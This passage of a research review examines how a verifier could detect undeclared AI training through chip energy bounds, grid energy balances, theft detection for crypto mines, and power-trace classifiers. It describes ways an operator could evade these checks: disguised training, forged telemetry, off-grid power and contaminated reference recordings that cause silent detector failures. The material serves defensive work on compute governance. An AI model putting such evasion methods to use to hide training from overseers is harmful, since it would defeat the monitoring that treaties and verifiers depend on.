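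Honest operators often work near the worst case. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical speed, and at *h* = 0.5 the bound is still 1.0. But an operator could not use all the remaining capacity, because programs rarely reach a chip's published top speed. β∗ falls from 1.16 to 0.91 if we use the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues' programs reached.

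### How much a real chip has hidden

The bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use their minimum energy at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that they can, so β∗ may overstate how much work can be hidden. To find out how much a real machine could hide, they compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run did only the declared work. The cheating run did the same declared work with less energy and used the energy it saved for hidden work. It passed if its energy use stayed below the average for the honest runs plus three standard deviations.

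| Share of capacity declared | Hidden work that passed, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In every case the machine did nearly twice as much hidden work as declared work. The largest run passed narrowly, and the formula would have allowed 0.72 at that level of declared work. Time was one constraint, because the two kinds of work couldn't both fit into ten seconds when the declared share was above about 0.24. So the most an A100 can hide from a verifier who has the energy reading and can check the number format is between 0.41 and 1.16 of its capacity.

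### Re-running the declared work

A verifier can narrow this range by repeating some of the declared work. The operator keeps the program, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier picks random stretches of training between successive copies, re-runs them on computers both sides trust and checks whether the results match. For inference, the verifier re-runs a random sample of users' prompts.

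A modest sample can expose widespread cheating. If 5% of the recorded stretches are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is less likely to catch false records confined to a few places, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier also run tests that take fewer resources on the whole record.

Re-running also helps confirm that the declared work took place, as the derivation of β assumes. Without this check, the operator could declare work that never ran and use its energy and time for something else. With the A100's numbers, a false declaration of about 41% of capacity would account for the energy of a chip that ran hidden 8-bit work at full speed for the whole period. The bound would then be 2, the most the chip can do.

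An honest program may not give exactly the same results twice, because the hardware introduces small random differences. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. It is harder to catch an operator who overstates how much computing the declared work needed. The verifier would have to look for repeated submissions and unnecessary steps in the code.

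Some repetition is legitimate. Training programs often calculate the same intermediate results twice to save memory, so the chip performs more operations than the training method requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might use this gap to hide other work. A verifier could limit how many operations the operator may repeat, but banning all repetition would make training less efficient.

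The main political obstacle is secrecy, because the verifier's computers need the operator's code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Scher and Thiergart compare how sensitive this information could be, in some possible futures, to the locations of nuclear weapons. In principle the trusted computers could report only whether the results match, but both sides would have to be sure that nothing else could leak.

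If they can agree on this, the verifier can also measure how much energy the declared work uses. The range from *r*₁ to *r*₂ then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found that measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and they assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With that difference, *s* falls from 2.14 to 0.10 and β∗ from 1.16 to 0.34.

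The difference could easily be larger in practice. *PRISM* (2025) reports that the time needed for the same type of matrix multiplication varied by 1.6% to 14% across more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips, partly because their clock speeds differed. Energy may not vary as much as time, but if the difference reached 0.2 picojoules, β∗ would be 0.54.

The verifier also needs to know the operator's clock speed, because it is linked to the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage changes could alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but they could not measure the effect because the computing service they used did not let them set the clock. The 20% energy saving in *Green500* suggests that the effect is substantial, though it corresponds to a factor of only 1.25. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work lowers β∗ only to about 1. No one yet has a deployable way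 to learn the clock speed without relying on the operator, though an antenna near the rack might pick it up.

### Narrowing what the hidden work could be

The lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues calculate, 0.059, also depends on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. The operations that used the least energy in their tests multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. They therefore also measured a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing real text mostly with 8-bit integers. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as the operations on zeros. If all hidden work uses at least that much energy per operation, β∗ falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

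They also point out that a chip busy with declared and hidden work never cools to its lowest idle power. Excluding the cold readings narrows the range of the overhead from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts and lowers β∗ to 0.059.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | What changes | β∗ |
|---|---|---|
| The energy reading and the declared number format | – | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | *r*₂ − *r*₁ falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
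| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layer | *c* rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm throughout | Δ*P*₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The step from 0.34 to 0.071 is the least secure. It relies on measurements of two versions of one layer, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work uses as much energy. The result is also oddly high, because the layer used more energy per operation than the most energy-intensive 16-bit matrix multiplication in their tests. Much of that energy probably went to moving data and to the parts of the layer that used 16-bit numbers, and better software might reduce both. An operator with a strong reason to save energy could therefore have a lower *c* than this step assumes.

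Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the last figure would improve from 0.059 to 0.030 if the verifier could measure the overhead directly instead of assuming a range for it.

### From one chip to a data centre

All these figures come from one model of chip and its built-in energy counter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared NVIDIA's built-in power sensors with an external meter. The errors were about 5%, and on the A100 and H100 the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time. NVIDIA does not say whether its energy counter has the same gaps. Any gaps should matter little here, because each measurement repeated the same steady work for at least a second and a half. A constant percentage error would cancel out, because *s* and *b* are ratios of energies.

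The meter that a verifier would install is a greater concern because it would sit outside the chip and also record power-supply losses and the electricity used by fans, making the overhead less certain. Another 41 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise β∗ only from 1.16 to 1.28 for a verifier who relies on the energy reading and the number format, but from 0.34 to 0.59 for one who also re-runs the declared work. More precise metering therefore helps most when the verifier can already re-run the work.

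Where to put the meters depends partly on cost. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by everything except the AI chips. Metering each chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers and installing thousands of devices. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) separately examines whether a power meter can reveal the kind of work being done.

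The verifier could instead count chip-hours, which doesn't require knowing the energy per operation. A meter on each server shows when its chips are active, and the verifier calculates the fewest chip-hours the declared work could have taken. Suppose 1,000 chips are active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the declared work needed at least 600,000. The operator would have to explain the other 120,000. Those hours might have gone to hidden work or just to inefficient software, because programs run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of a chip's top speed. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators improve their software so that fewer of them fail the test.

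Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to whole facilities, where chips share power supplies and cooling and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. But if the verifier metered every chip separately, it could add up the limits for the individual chips. At full speed, an A100 can perform 2.7 × 10²¹ operations on 16-bit numbers in a hundred days. With β∗ at 0.66, the value for hidden 16-bit work, the verifier could not rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, once a site had about 560 A100s, which have the computing capacity of about 180 H100s. Re-running the declared work at a known clock speed lowers β∗ for 16-bit work to 0.23 and raises the number to about 1,600 A100s, or 510 H100s. The treaty would monitor sites with the capacity of more than 16 H100s, so many of them could be large enough to hide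 a forbidden run from a verifier who relied on energy readings.

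## Finding undeclared loads on an electricity grid

A verifier can look for undeclared sites by checking whether known uses and losses account for all the electricity supplied to the grid. Utilities already do something similar to find stolen power. In several countries the thieves run illegal cryptocurrency mines, which are hidden computing sites, so the utilities' record shows how well such a search works in practice.

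### The energy balance and its error

Over a given period, let *S* be the energy supplied to an area, *K* the energy that known uses account for, and *L* the energy lost as heat in wires and transformers. The unexplained energy is

*U* = *S* − *K* − *L*.

For a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers, *S* is a single meter reading at the substation. For a city, *S* is the power arriving over transmission lines plus the output of local plants. For a country, it is all generation plus imports minus exports.

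Utilities use the sum of their customers' meter readings for *K*, so *U* consists mostly of theft and error. A hidden data centre that paid its bills would not show up in *U*. A verifier could count a customer's energy as known only after establishing what the customer used it for, which is much more work than adding up meter readings.

*U* is rarely zero even with no hidden load, because every term has an error. Random errors largely cancel. Suppose 10,000 customers draw 100 kilowatts each, for a total of one gigawatt, and each meter has an independent random error of 1%, or one kilowatt. The error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of meters, so it is about 100 kilowatts, or 0.01%.

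Systematic errors push all the readings the same way, so they do not cancel. They can come from a batch of meters with the same calibration fault, or from the estimate of losses. If the wires lose 5% of the energy and the engineers' estimate of that loss is wrong by a tenth, the balance is off by 0.5% of the supply, and adding meters or running them for longer does not reduce that error.

A systematic uncertainty of 0.5% on one gigawatt is 5 megawatts. To limit false alarms, verifiers might raise an alarm only when *U* exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once in 740 tests. The threshold is then 15 megawatts, enough for roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 10,000 to 12,500 with cooling and other overhead. A load of that size would set off the alarm only half the time. To be detected 95% of the time, it would have to be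 about 23 megawatts.

The threshold shrinks with the area.

| Area | Supply | 0.5% uncertainty | Three-sigma threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood transformer | 500 kilowatts | 2.5 kilowatts | 7.5 kilowatts |
| Feeder | 10 megawatts | 50 kilowatts | 150 kilowatts |
| City | 1 gigawatt | 5 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
| Country | 100 gigawatts | 500 megawatts | 1.5 gigawatts |

A meter on every neighbourhood transformer could therefore reveal 16 H100s running on stolen power, the threshold for mandatory monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A one-gigawatt city would need about 2,000 meters, and each round of tests would produce about three false alarms.

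### Slow diversion

An operator who adds load gradually may never exceed a three-sigma threshold on any one day. Statisticians use a cumulative-sum test for this, a method that the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each day the verifier compares the unexplained energy with its usual average and expresses the difference *x* in standard deviations of the daily variation. The verifier then subtracts a small allowance *k* and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero:

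*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

The test raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. With the common choices *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, it detects a constant extra load of one standard deviation after about ten days on average and gives a false alarm about once every 930 days. A daily three-sigma test takes about 44 days to detect the same load and gives false alarms slightly more often.

Comparing a feeder's readings with its own past readings also cancels any constant systematic error, but it cancels a hidden load too if the load was already running when the record began. A meter whose calibration drifts produces the same steady rise as a real diversion.

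Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they check that nobody has removed plutonium from a plant. They add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments and the closing stock, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If the measurement uncertainty is 1%, one standard deviation is 80 kilograms, and an alarm set at three standard deviations requires a loss of 240 kilograms, enough for about thirty bombs. The error grows with the amount the plant handles while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, so inspectors draw up balances more often and add cameras and seals.

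The comparison suggests that a fixed limit on training would be hard to enforce with city-wide balances. At one picojoule per operation, 15 megawatts of computers running at full speed would complete 10²⁴ operations in under 19 hours and 10²⁶ in about 77 days.

### How utilities look for theft

Utilities can compare the energy entering a line or transformer with the readings of the customers it serves, or search each customer's readings for odd patterns. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers* (2019) tested the first method on a model grid with real smart-meter readings. One test simulated theft by eleven households over six months, some bypassing their meters and others having no smart meter. The calculated losses on the affected line were high enough to reveal the theft. But the study did not test the method on real thefts, and the method can only narrow a search to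 one line.

A method with low published error rates can still flag more innocent customers than thieves. *EnThM* (2026), which checks meter data at successive levels of the grid, reports a detection rate of 99.88% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Its test used 500 faulty data values, and thieves who adapt to the method may be harder to catch. Even if a utility with ten million customers achieved those rates for each customer, one round of checks would flag about 25,000 innocent customers. If 14,000 customers were stealing, fewer than four in ten flags would be correct.

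Results in the field are much worse. According to *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020), the data-driven models that China's State Grid had been using caught none of the electricity thieves found in Zhejiang province in 2018. The study proposes a model that combines a customer's readings with the weather and the unexplained losses nearby, to find customers who appear to use little electricity in hot weather, when air conditioning should raise their consumption, while local losses rise abnormally. Field checks in Hangzhou showed that such a model is hard to score. Inspectors strongly suspected six users of theft but found no clear evidence, perhaps because the users had restored their meters before the visit, so the six could be counted as either successes or false alarms.

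### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers day and night to earn digital coins. Electricity is their main running cost, so they can save money by stealing it. Some governments have banned mining to protect the grid.

Malaysia allows cryptocurrency mining if the operator pays for power and taxes. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) reports that illegal miners at 13,827 premises cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) between 2020 and August 2025. If the stolen power was worth 0.40 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the miners drew an average of about 230 megawatts over that period. Between 2022 and July 2026, the authorities seized over 75,000 machines and made 629 arrests, according to *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (The Star,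 2026).

Tenaga keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants to guide its inspections. It is also testing meters on transformers at distribution substations, and has installed smart meters that help it detect tampering (New Straits Times, *TNB loses RM4.57b to illegal crypto mining premises*, 2025). *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, by Weeks, Chan and Ismail, also describes drones used to find unexpected heat and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some miners played recorded nature sounds to cover the noise of their machines, which led neighbours to complain about unusual bird noises.

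Kuwait is unusual in having published the electricity load before and after a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. In April 2025, officials raided homes in Al-Wafrah, in the far south, where the electricity ministry had identified about 100 homes used for mining. Some used up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity, according to Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports that the load on the area's main transformer stations then fell from 85 megawatts to 36, even though the weather was getting hotter.

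More than half the area's load had therefore gone to something other than ordinary household use, far more than meter error could plausibly explain. But a drop of 49 megawatts is hard to explain with only 100 homes. Each would have had to use an average of 490 kilowatts, while the ministry's example of extreme use was a home that exceeded 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, an average of roughly 135 kilowatts. A few homes may have used far more than that, or miners elsewhere in the area may have switched off when the raids began.

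Undeclared cryptocurrency mining is a larger problem in Iran, but the figures are less certain. In July 2025 an official of the state power company, Tavanir, put mining at nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5% of national consumption, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Tavanir's best evidence came from an internet outage during the conflict with Israel, when national demand fell by 2,400 megawatts. The company attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline, but the war presumably closed offices and factories too. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* reports that another Iranian electricity official counted only 427,000 active machines, using 1,400 megawatts. A utility can evidently know that it has a large hidden load and still be unsure of its size by a factor of nearly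 two.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of Iran's detection rate. By July 2025 the authorities had seized over 250,000 machines. If between 427,000 and 900,000 were still running, the authorities had found between a fifth and just over a third of the total, not counting machines that miners had replaced. Some of the sites were small. WANA's figures for Tehran province work out at 14 machines and 32 kilowatts per site, not much more than 16 H100s would need with cooling. Tavanir pays up to about $2,300 for a tip, and its officials say public cooperation has been crucial. Iran was still offering rewards in June 2026, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026).

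The largest known removal of computing from a grid barely changed national electricity use. China hosted more than half the world's Bitcoin mining until it banned the activity in May 2021. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) compared electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in the others before and after the ban, allowing for weather and seasonal patterns. Use in the mining provinces fell by about 5%, or 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month in total, an average of 6.4 gigawatts. This was only 0.59% of China's electricity use, so a national balance with a 0.5% uncertainty could not have distinguished it from error. George and colleagues could measure the change because they knew when it had happened and where to look, but a verifier searching for a secret programme would not have that information.

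### What a flat load suggests

The homes in Al-Wafrah also stood out because their load stayed high at all hours, without the usual variation between day and night or between seasons, according to The Times Kuwait. A household normally uses less electricity when people are asleep or away, so a constant load of 100 kilowatts in a house is strong evidence of something unusual. This test works even if the customer pays for all the electricity.

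A high, continuous load is much weaker evidence of hidden computing among businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten list other businesses with such loads, including telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. At 10 megawatts, investigators would have to distinguish a hidden AI site from these and from an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide. They could also mistake it for a legal cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 of these in the United States. At one megawatt, the innocent explanations include large hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, about 100 H100-equivalents, the site would not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Iranian officials say that cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to identify in large industrial areas.

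A verifier could shorten the list by checking whether each customer's stated business explains its load. For example, a paper mill takes deliveries of pulp, and a cold store has lorries at its loading bays. A load divided among many homes is even harder to find, because no single customer has to look unusual.

### Sites that generate their own power

None of these methods works on a site that is not connected to the grid. Some miners in Sichuan, one of the four mining provinces, may have moved to such sites after the Chinese ban. George and colleagues found no fall in the province's electricity use and suggest that miners may have turned to small hydroelectric dams that regulators could not monitor. They also note that Sichuan was slower to enforce the ban, which could explain the result on its own.

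If the generators burn fuel, the verifier can draw up a fuel balance instead. A 10-megawatt site with generators that are 40% efficient burns fuel at a rate of 25 megawatts. That takes about 57,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which in practice requires a pipeline, or 60,000 litres of diesel, which fills roughly two road tankers. Gas companies meter what they deliver, and large turbines often need an air-pollution permit that lists their capacity. A 20-kilowatt site with a diesel generator would burn about 160 litres a day, less than one oil drum holds.

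Fuel accounts are also less precise than electricity accounts, because the verifier has to know how efficient the generators are. Gas that yields 100 megawatts at 35% efficiency yields 114 megawatts at 40%, so a verifier unsure which figure applied could miss a 14-megawatt load. A permit shows how much a turbine could generate but not how much it did. Solar panels and dams need no fuel, though a solar farm able to run 10 megawatts of computers around the clock would cover a large area.

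Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to evade power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity may make private power plants common, and a turbine beside a large building would then no longer attract attention.

Grid records and most fuel records also belong to companies, which have to agree to share them. In Malaysia, Kuwait and Iran, the power suppliers wanted to find the cryptocurrency mines because the mines were costing them money and overloading their equipment. A government that built a secret data centre could order its utility to supply the power and alter the records. A foreign verifier would then need its own meters at the power stations and on the main transmission lines, and the government would have a strong reason to refuse them.

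## Recognising AI training from one chip's power draw

Energy accounts do not show whether a chip is training a model or running one (inference), and many of the proposed limits apply only to training. Three studies in 2026 tried to tell the two apart by recording how a single chip, or the chips in a single server, behaved from moment to moment. All three rely on the fact that training includes calculations that inference does not need.

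### The phases of a training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of examples through the model's layers and measures the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works from the last layer to the first and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. In the parameter update, the chip uses these values, called gradients, to change the parameters. Chips that share a training run must also exchange gradients or other results during each step.

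The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If a layer multiplies its inputs *X* by a matrix of parameters *W* to produce its outputs, *Y* = *XW*, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication. The backward pass takes two, both using *G*, the gradient of the error with respect to *Y*. The chip calculates *X*ᵀ*G*, the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and *GW*ᵀ, which it needs for the layer before. Timings in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) fit this ratio. In six language models trained on NVIDIA A100s, the forward pass took 29–34% of the time and the backward pass 58–65%, while the update and the exchange of data between chips took 3–11%.

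Inference does not change the model's parameters, so it needs only the forward pass, without gradients or updates. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). Prefill involves intensive arithmetic and closely resembles the forward pass in training. During decoding, the chip keeps fetching the parameters from memory and does little arithmetic with them, so it draws less power.

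### How the phases appear in the current

In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) trained a small language model on a consumer graphics card and recorded the card's current with an oscilloscope. Power draw was high and fairly steady during the forward pass and more variable during the backward pass. When training paused to save a copy of the model, the current fell from near its peak almost to the idle level within milliseconds.

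Data-centre chips behave similarly. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Power was high for a short interval, then less even over a longer one, with regular drops when the program saved its progress. Under continuous load, power during inference also rose and fell as prefill alternated with decoding, but without those large periodic drops.

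The parameter update is the most distinctive phase. The chip reads and rewrites every parameter it is training but does little arithmetic on each, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the current fluctuates less during the update than in the other two phases. Almost all the fluctuations they recorded were below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases differed most clearly below 200.

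A verifier needs this detail because overall activity is a poor guide to whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how much arithmetic an H100 did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups they tested, this ratio was within the range for training.

### Classifying the chip's own readings

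Rahman and Tajdari's main experiment used telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data traffic. That sampling rate is too slow to separate the phases of most training steps. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software also averages its power readings over one second, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes filters in modern chips that smooth out short spikes. A detector that uses telemetry therefore has to look for slower patterns and for relations between readings, such as how power and memory use change together.

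The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, with up to eight chips in one machine. The runs included training, inference and other work such as rendering and scientific simulation. Rahman and Tajdari gave labelled examples of each to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of half-minute recordings as training or not, and did almost as well on five-second recordings. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings without training.

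The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. A forest trained on data from eight of the nine chip models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. The training examples had to be varied, because forests trained on data from a single consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and rebuilt the detector after each round. To simulate unforeseen disguises, they left each family out of the detector's examples in turn, then tested the detector on it. The average detection rate was 92%, but it fell to 43% in the hardest case, which came from the last round, when the evader could study the previous version of the detector. The detector caught every disguise it had examples of, so an operator would gain most from one that the verifier had not anticipated.

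Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless think the verifier has the advantage, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. The ratio is correct, but a verifier can use it only by knowing how much text the chip processed, and would normally have to take the operator's word for that. Better evidence for their view comes from the tests that spread disguised training over several chips in one machine. The detector caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because the chips had to exchange so much data.

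### Who controls the reading

Telemetry comes from chips that the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the readings are secure against tampering.

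Telemetry is more useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to a foreign verifier. A customer controls the programs that run on a rented chip but not the host machine, so the company can collect the readings itself. A foreign verifier does not control the data centre's machines.

A simple external meter can detect power use that the chip's telemetry misses. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the graphics chip's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts with some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. The graphics chip's readings did not include any of this power.

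Gargiulo and Kulp used a more sensitive instrument, a Rogowski coil, which is a loop that fits around a power cable and produces a voltage when the current changes. They put it on the cable supplying an NVIDIA H200 and took ten million samples a second. The coil measures only one quantity and does not register steady current, but the measurement does not rely on the operator's software. Unlike an antenna, the coil has to be on the cable, so the verifier needs physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a verifier would also have to protect the coil against tampering and would probably need staff on site.

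The dataset contained 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each of which ran inference and three kinds of training ten times per task. The other 250 came from 25 workloads without AI, including an idle chip. A random forest classified the traces as training, inference or other work with 97% accuracy, even though its training data included no traces from the language models in the test. It used only the pattern of the current, not its absolute strength, so an operator could not mislead it just by weakening the signal.

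Accuracy was still 95% at a slower rate of about 38,000 samples a second, so a verifier could use much cheaper equipment.

### What disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. The table gives the detection rates and how much each disguise slowed training. They measured the slowdown on four of the models, and the ranges for detection are 95% confidence intervals across all seventeen.

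| Disguise | Training speed lost | Detected with no disguised examples | Detected with examples of the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Disguise D was hard to detect because the parameter update took up only about 1% of the recording. Most of the forest's measurements describe the whole five seconds, so such a brief event hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update directly. They calculated the strength of the current's fluctuations throughout the recording and measured the deepest dip:

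*d* = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median).

A steady signal gives a *d* near 0, while traces with disguise D had a median of about 0.68. The rule relabels a trace as training if *d* exceeds a set threshold and the remaining fluctuations are mostly slow, which excludes dips caused by the chip being idle. The rule raised detection of disguise D from 48–88% to at least 98%. The threshold was chosen so that the rule added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings used to set it, but the rule did add some on recordings that had been kept aside.

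An operator who loses 28% of training speed needs 1.4 times as many chip-hours, and one who loses 69% needs 3.3 times as many. Disguise D also limits what the training can achieve, because it restricts which parameters the operator can change. These are serious drawbacks for a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not for a government. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state determined to break an agreement might accept training that took twice as long.

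### Learning what is permitted

Both studies taught a detector to recognise training, and in both it did worst on disguises that were not among its examples. Scher and Thiergart had instead proposed looking for departures from known, permitted work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record their power draw as a reference. After that, inspectors would need only the power readings, and would investigate whenever these differed from the reference. This would leave the operator far fewer ways to disguise training, because its power draw would have to resemble that of the particular work in the reference, not just look unlike training.

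Kimpson tested this idea on an H200 with a Rogowski coil, using 23.4 hours of recordings of one small language model (168 million parameters). The declared work was decoding, prefill and idling. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits its data at random and gives higher scores to recordings that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson built the forest only from recordings of declared work, and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of a separate set of declared-work recordings did not exceed.

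Without being given any examples of training, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows with decoding and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously through a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The detector scored a new window every second and started an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes. In 47 of them an alarm was already on when the training began, and in the rest the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

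The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour. It raised none during the half-hour of decoding, which is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site, because 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day. A verifier would have to require longer or stronger deviations before sending inspectors, and no one has measured how much hidden training would then go undetected.

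An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip's work does not match the declaration, whereas a classifier's alarm indicates training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and it scored that work no lower than training. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but does not establish a violation.

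Kimpson also built a classifier from labelled recordings made on the same H200. It too caught all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the half-hour of decoding. Classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces did worse on the new recordings. One built only from their ordinary traces entirely missed a run in which training was hidden beside inference. Another that added their disguised traces caught that run but labelled every window of prefill as training. Both approaches therefore depend on good examples of the declared work, and the classifier also needs examples of training.

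### When the reference is wrong

The reference is the weakest part of the method because it has to come from the operator's own chips while the operator controls them. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a faulty reference causes alarms during declared work, from silent ones, in which the detector misses hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Which type occurs can depend on which recordings were used to build the forest and which were used to set the threshold.

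| Forest built from | Threshold set from | Hidden episodes missed | During declared idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefill, idling | Decoding, idling | 0 of 188 | One alarm | None |
| Decoding | Decoding | Not meaningful, as the alarm was usually already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time | Loud |
| Decoding | Decoding, idling | 188 of 188 | No alarms | Silent |

In the loud case, the verifier had recorded no idling, so the detector treated idling as undeclared work. This made the detector useless, but the verifier would notice at once. In the silent case, the recordings used to train the forest included no idling, so idling got high scores. The recordings used to set the threshold did include idling, which pushed the threshold above those scores. Hidden training scored lower than idling, so the detector missed it. An honest mistake in sorting the recordings would be enough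 to cause this.

Training during the reference recording also makes the detector fail without warning. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recordings used to set it score above it. If about 5% of those recordings contain training, the threshold can rise into the range of scores that training produces. When Kimpson added this much training, the detection rate for one disguised run fell from 100% to zero. Training in the recordings used to build the forest has a similar effect, because the detector then treats it as permitted.

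The verifier can check for silent failures by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the detector flags it. The silent detector in the table flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one test would have exposed it. But the detector with the contaminated threshold would have passed this test, because it flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run completely. The test training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might, so the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even though it doesn't need them to build it.

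A reference recorded in a single session is not enough either. When Kimpson made references from a few minutes of decoding on one day, they wrongly flagged 29% of decoding on other days and 11% of the rest of the same session. The full reference, recorded on several days, wrongly flagged less than 1%.

Someone must therefore watch the recordings being made and confirm that the chip is running only what the operator declares. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site temporarily, with restricted communications, because they would see some of the operator's most valuable secrets. They would also have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work. Baker and colleagues propose making the reference recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which prevents the operator from contaminating them but works only if the same program produces nearly the same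 signal on different chips. Kimpson notes a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is genuine.

### What the tests left out

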